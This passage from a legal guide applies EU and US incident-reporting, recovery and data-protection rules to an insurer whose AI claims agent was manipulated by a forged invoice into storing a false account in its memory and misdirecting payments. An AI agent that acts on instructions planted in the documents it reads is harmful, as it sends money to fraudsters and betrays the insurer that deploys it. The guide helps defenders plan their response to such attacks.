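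The quality of an organisation's backups can affect which reporting deadline applies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests treating a disruption as irreversible if, for example, essential records such as patient data or financial transactions are lost or corrupt and nobody can reliably restore them. A power company that can rebuild its records from a protected backup may therefore not have to report within two days. If it doesn't yet know whether it can rebuild them, the draft advises it to send an initial report within the two days.

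Financial firms will usually have less to report under Article 73. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, then under the AI Act it reports only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* applies this to firms under DORA, which would still report discriminatory loan approvals, for example. Under the omnibus, if one company or group develops both the model and the system built on it, reports generally go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, though there are exceptions for financial institutions.

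### Altering a system before informing the authorities

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay and take corrective action. But under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. Restoring an agent's memory overwrites the entry that caused the harm, so restoring it before informing the authorities could break this rule.

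The rule in Article 73 restricts investigations and doesn't mention containment. The provider must inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, but nothing in Article 73 requires the provider to leave a harmful system untouched in the meantime.

Under the Commission's draft, the rule applies more broadly, and authorities must be told before any alteration that could negatively affect their assessment. Examples include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified logs. Removing a payment permission from an agent's own settings might also count. The draft isn't binding, and it would be perverse to let an agent keep harming people until an authority had been notified, particularly since Article 20 requires immediate action.

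Responders can mostly avoid the problem by taking steps in the right order. They first cut permissions at the check outside the model, which leaves the agent unchanged, and take a snapshot. They then tell the authority which parts they will alter and when, and only after that do they repair the memory or settings. If they can stop the harm only by altering the agent, they should do so, save what they can, and immediately report the change and the reason for it.

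### Repairs that need a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

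No list says which repairs qualify. Applied to the repairs discussed earlier, the definition suggests the following:

| Repair | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reload the assessed version of the instructions and settings | Probably not | The system returns to the state the provider assessed |
| Delete a false memory entry | Probably not | The stored facts change, but the design doesn't |
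| Remove permissions | Usually not | The agent does less, unless the cut disables logging or oversight |
| Switch to a different language model | Quite possibly | Earlier tests of accuracy and robustness covered the old model |
| Use the agent for a new kind of decision | Yes, if its intended purpose changes | The provider assessed it for another purpose |

As a practical remedy, a provider can include its reduced modes, its emergency restrictions and a tested substitute model in the first assessment. Switching to them during an incident is then a planned change under the words "foresee or plan". A provider that writes its runbook only after the assessment loses this advantage.

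A new assessment need not take months, since for most Annex III uses, including insurance pricing, the provider carries it out without an outside body. The provider may still have trouble deciding what counts as compliance. Providers that follow harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply, but only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

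A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. Under the omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and tools must also agree in writing with the provider on what information and help they will give, and the omnibus adds fines for breaking either rule. These duties are in the postponed sections, but a response team needs such an agreement with its model vendor now.

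Significantly redesigning an older agent after an attack can bring it under the high-risk rules for the first time. Suppose the insurer puts a health-pricing agent into service in 2026 and leaves its design alone. The agent stays outside those rules after December 2027. If an attack in 2028 forces the insurer to redesign it significantly, the whole set of duties applies while the insurer is still recovering. An organisation with such an agent should decide beforehand whether it would repair the agent or retire it.

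### DORA and the recovery plan

DORA already applies to the insurer, unless the insurer is small enough to be exempt. It covers the claims agent and its memory because they are part of the insurer's information systems, even though the law never mentions language models. Article 11 deals with response and recovery, and Article 12 deals with backups and restoration.

| DORA rule | At the insurer |
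|---|---|
| Internal auditors independently review the response and recovery plans (Article 11) | Someone outside the response team reviews the runbook |
| The firm tests its plans at least once a year, and after substantive changes to systems behind critical or important functions (Article 11) | Staff rehearse a manipulation and the switch to manual payments |
| The firm keeps records of its activities before and during a disruption (Article 11) | The recovery log covers the whole incident |
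| The firm restores backups on systems physically and logically separate from the source (Article 12) | Staff load the 08:00 backup on another machine under another account |
| The firm checks and reconciles data during recovery (Article 12) | Staff compare memory entries with documents, and payments with the bank's records |

The smallest firms are exempt from the independent audit. The law requires all other firms to test at least once a year, but the quarterly exercises that CoSAI recommends are optional.

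When a firm restores backup data using its own systems, the rule on separate systems requires physical as well as logical separation, which is stricter than many technical teams expect. A second container on the same server separates the restored agent only logically. The insurer's runbook calls for "an isolated copy" of the agent, and an auditor could fairly ask where that copy runs.

Article 12 also requires checks that maintain "the highest level of data integrity". Engineers often check integrity by comparing a restored file's fingerprint with the original's. The 11:00 backup would pass this test despite its false account number. To meet the rule's purpose, staff have to check the memory's contents against sources the agent could not alter. They also have to reconcile any data they rebuild with outside parties' records, including the bank's.

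DORA also requires contracts with technology suppliers to settle how the supplier will help in an incident, at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. The insurer can use these terms to obtain logs and the model's version history from its vendor.

### Whether a 9,000-euro loss is a major incident

A financial firm must record every incident that affects its information systems, but it has to report only major ones. Under a 2024 EU regulation (Delegated Regulation 2024/1772), an incident is major only if it affects critical services, which include financial services that need a licence and systems that support critical or important functions. Paying claims very probably counts as a critical service. The incident must also either involve successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, or meet at least two of the thresholds below.

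If the claims agent makes all of the insurer's repair payments and works eight hours a day at 16 payments an hour, it makes 128 payments a day, worth 192,000 euros in total.

| Threshold | Limit | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | For example, more than 10 percent of the service's clients, or of its daily payments by number or value | 6 of 128 payments, or 4.7 percent |
| Reputation | For example, press coverage or repeated complaints | Not met so far |
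| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime for a critical service | Depends on the recovery |
| Geographical spread | Effects in at least two EU countries | Not met if all those affected are in one country |
| Data | Damage to data that harms business objectives or compliance | Arguable, because of the false account |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above 100,000 euros | 9,000 euros plus staff and legal costs |

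The loss alone therefore falls far short of the economic threshold. The test does not subtract money that the insurer recovers, so the loss still counts as 9,000 euros even after the bank returns 6,000. Staff time and legal fees would have to add another 91,000 euros before the insurer crossed the threshold.

A poor recovery could make the incident major, however. In the case where the expired logins stopped payments for four hours, the downtime exceeded the two-hour limit and 64 invoices were delayed. If delayed payments count as affected, these and the 6 false payments make up 70 of 128 payments, or 55 percent, which exceeds the transaction limit as well. If manual payments had started after half an hour as planned, 8 delayed and 6 false payments would still exceed the transaction limit at 10.9 percent, but the downtime would be well within its limit. The insurer would then have to ask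 whether the incident lasted more than 24 hours, since its duration is counted until it is resolved, which may be later than the memory repair.

The condition on unauthorised access is harder to apply to a manipulated agent. The forger sent an invoice through the normal channel without logging in to anything, and the agent used its own valid access. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the forger did not gain unauthorised access. A supervisor might argue that the forger changed the insurer's stored data without permission, which is the harm the rule is meant to catch. If the supervisor is right, the incident is major whatever the sum. Until an authority clarifies this, the insurer should record its reasoning and ask its supervisor.

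The firm also has to assess two incidents together if they occur within six months and have the same apparent root cause. A second successful forgery in the spring could therefore make an incident from the previous autumn reportable.

### Reporting deadlines

| | DORA | NIS2 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Major incident | Significant incident, such as one that can cause severe disruption or financial loss | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
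| First report | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness | Within 72 hours of awareness, where feasible |
| Second report | Within 72 hours of the first report | Within 72 hours of awareness | Missing details as they become available |
| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | Within one month of the second report | None required |
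| People affected | Clients, without undue delay, if the incident affects their financial interests | Users of the service, where appropriate | The people concerned, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |

Suppose the insurer becomes aware of the incident at 11:30 on day 1 and classifies it as major at 13:30. The first report is due four hours after classification or 24 hours after awareness, whichever is earlier, so the deadline is 17:30 on day 1. The intermediate report is due 72 hours after the insurer sends the first. If the insurer sends the first report at 15:00 instead of 17:30, the intermediate report is due by 15:00 on day 4 instead of 17:30. The final report is due one month after the intermediate report or, if that report was updated, after the latest update. When a deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, most insurers may report by noon on the next working day.

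Delaying the classification gains little. If staff classified the incident at 09:30 on day 2, the 24-hour limit would leave them two hours to report it. If they classified it after the 24 hours had passed, they would have four hours from the classification and would have to explain the delay. The memory repair ended at 15:35 on day 1, so the insurer could describe it in a first report sent on time. DORA has no equivalent of Article 73(6), so it doesn't require staff to report before they repair.

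NIS2 would not apply in this case because its lists include banks but not insurers, and DORA's reporting rules take precedence for the financial firms NIS2 does list. If the manipulated agent were in a hospital, NIS2 would usually apply, and the hospital would have to send an early warning by 11:30 on day 2 and a fuller notification by 11:30 on day 4.

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If the garage belongs to a sole trader, its bank details are personal data and the false entry altered them, but the risk to the owner is small once the insurer has paid what it owes. The insurer would have to document the breach but could probably justify not reporting it. If the agent had emailed a customer's medical report to the forger, the insurer would have to notify the data protection authority by 11:30 on day 4, and would almost certainly have to warn the customer.

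These GDPR rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position on a separate omnibus for data protection and cyber reporting. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the omnibus would extend the deadline to 96 hours, require notification only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and give each country a single entry point for reports under different EU laws. These changes are not law, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had adopted its own position. A runbook written today should therefore use the current 72-hour deadline.

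### Reporting in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements take effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

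The proposed rule would cover companies in 16 sectors, including financial services, that are too large to count as small businesses, as well as some smaller organisations such as certain hospitals. One security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) puts the total at about 316,000 organisations. The article also reports that they would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years. The claims agent's loss would probably not be "substantial" under the proposal, which requires a serious loss of data integrity, major disruption or similar effects.

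The SEC's disclosure rule, already in force, requires a US-listed company that files domestic reports to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline runs from that determination rather than from discovery, but the company may not delay the determination unreasonably. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the duty will continue alongside CIRCIA. A loss of 9,000 euros would hardly ever be material by itself, but the discovery that an agent with access to all customer files had followed an outsider's instructions for months might be.

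California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, that results in death or injury. The law would not cover the insurer, and the insurer's model vendor would not have to report the six misdirected payments.

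### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Investigators want to keep everything the agent read, while the GDPR requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The October practices call for keeping reasoning traces and refused tool calls, and the National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these practices with their privacy duties and retention schedules before an incident. The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the GDPR's limits depend on the purpose for which data is held. The insurer may keep a claim file as evidence of fraud after it no longer needs the file to process the claim, provided that it restricts access and sets a date for deletion or review.

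Suppose a customer whose claim is among the six asks the insurer to erase her data. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and for establishing or defending legal claims. The insurer can refuse to delete the payment record it needs for a claim against the forger or its bank, but it can't use the legal claims exception to keep her unrelated medical letters in the agent's memory.

The GDPR also requires organisations to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. That supports deleting the false account from the live memory and keeping a copy in the evidence store, where it accurately records what the agent had read. Marking the entry as invalid but leaving it in place is riskier, both legally and in practice. In a pending case described by Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, a Belgian diocese crossed out a former member's details in its baptismal register but left them readable.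 An adviser to the EU's highest court concluded in October that if erasure is required, the Church must obscure the details that identify him. The opinion isn't binding, and a register differs from a database, but an entry marked invalid is similar in that the agent can still read it.

Restoring a backup can undo earlier deletions too. If the insurer erased a customer's data at 10:00, restoring the 08:00 backup brings it back. Staff should keep a list of erasures outside the agent, with as little personal data in it as possible, and repeat those erasures after every restore.

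The omnibus also lets the AI Office order operators under its supervision to keep all data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. The runbook should therefore include a way to stop automatic deletion for selected records. Switching off all deletion would be simpler, but it would also keep the data of thousands of people who have nothing to do with the incident.

### Fast restoration and careful review

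Two of DORA's requirements can conflict during recovery. Article 11 requires firms to prioritize resuming their activities, and Article 12 requires them to check and reconcile data. A manager under pressure could cite Article 11 to justify putting the claims agent back to work that afternoon, and an auditor could cite Article 12 to object.

The recovery time objectives in Article 12 help resolve this because they apply to the firm's functions, not to particular software. The function here is paying claims, and DORA does not require the agent itself to return quickly. The insurer can therefore keep its separate targets for payments and for the agent's authority.

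Restoring the service conflicts with making the necessary checks when people can't take over from the agent, for instance if it balances an electricity grid faster than any operator could. If the organisation has no tested fallback, the law still requires it to do both at the same time, and to explain to its supervisor afterwards which checks it postponed and who accepted the risk.
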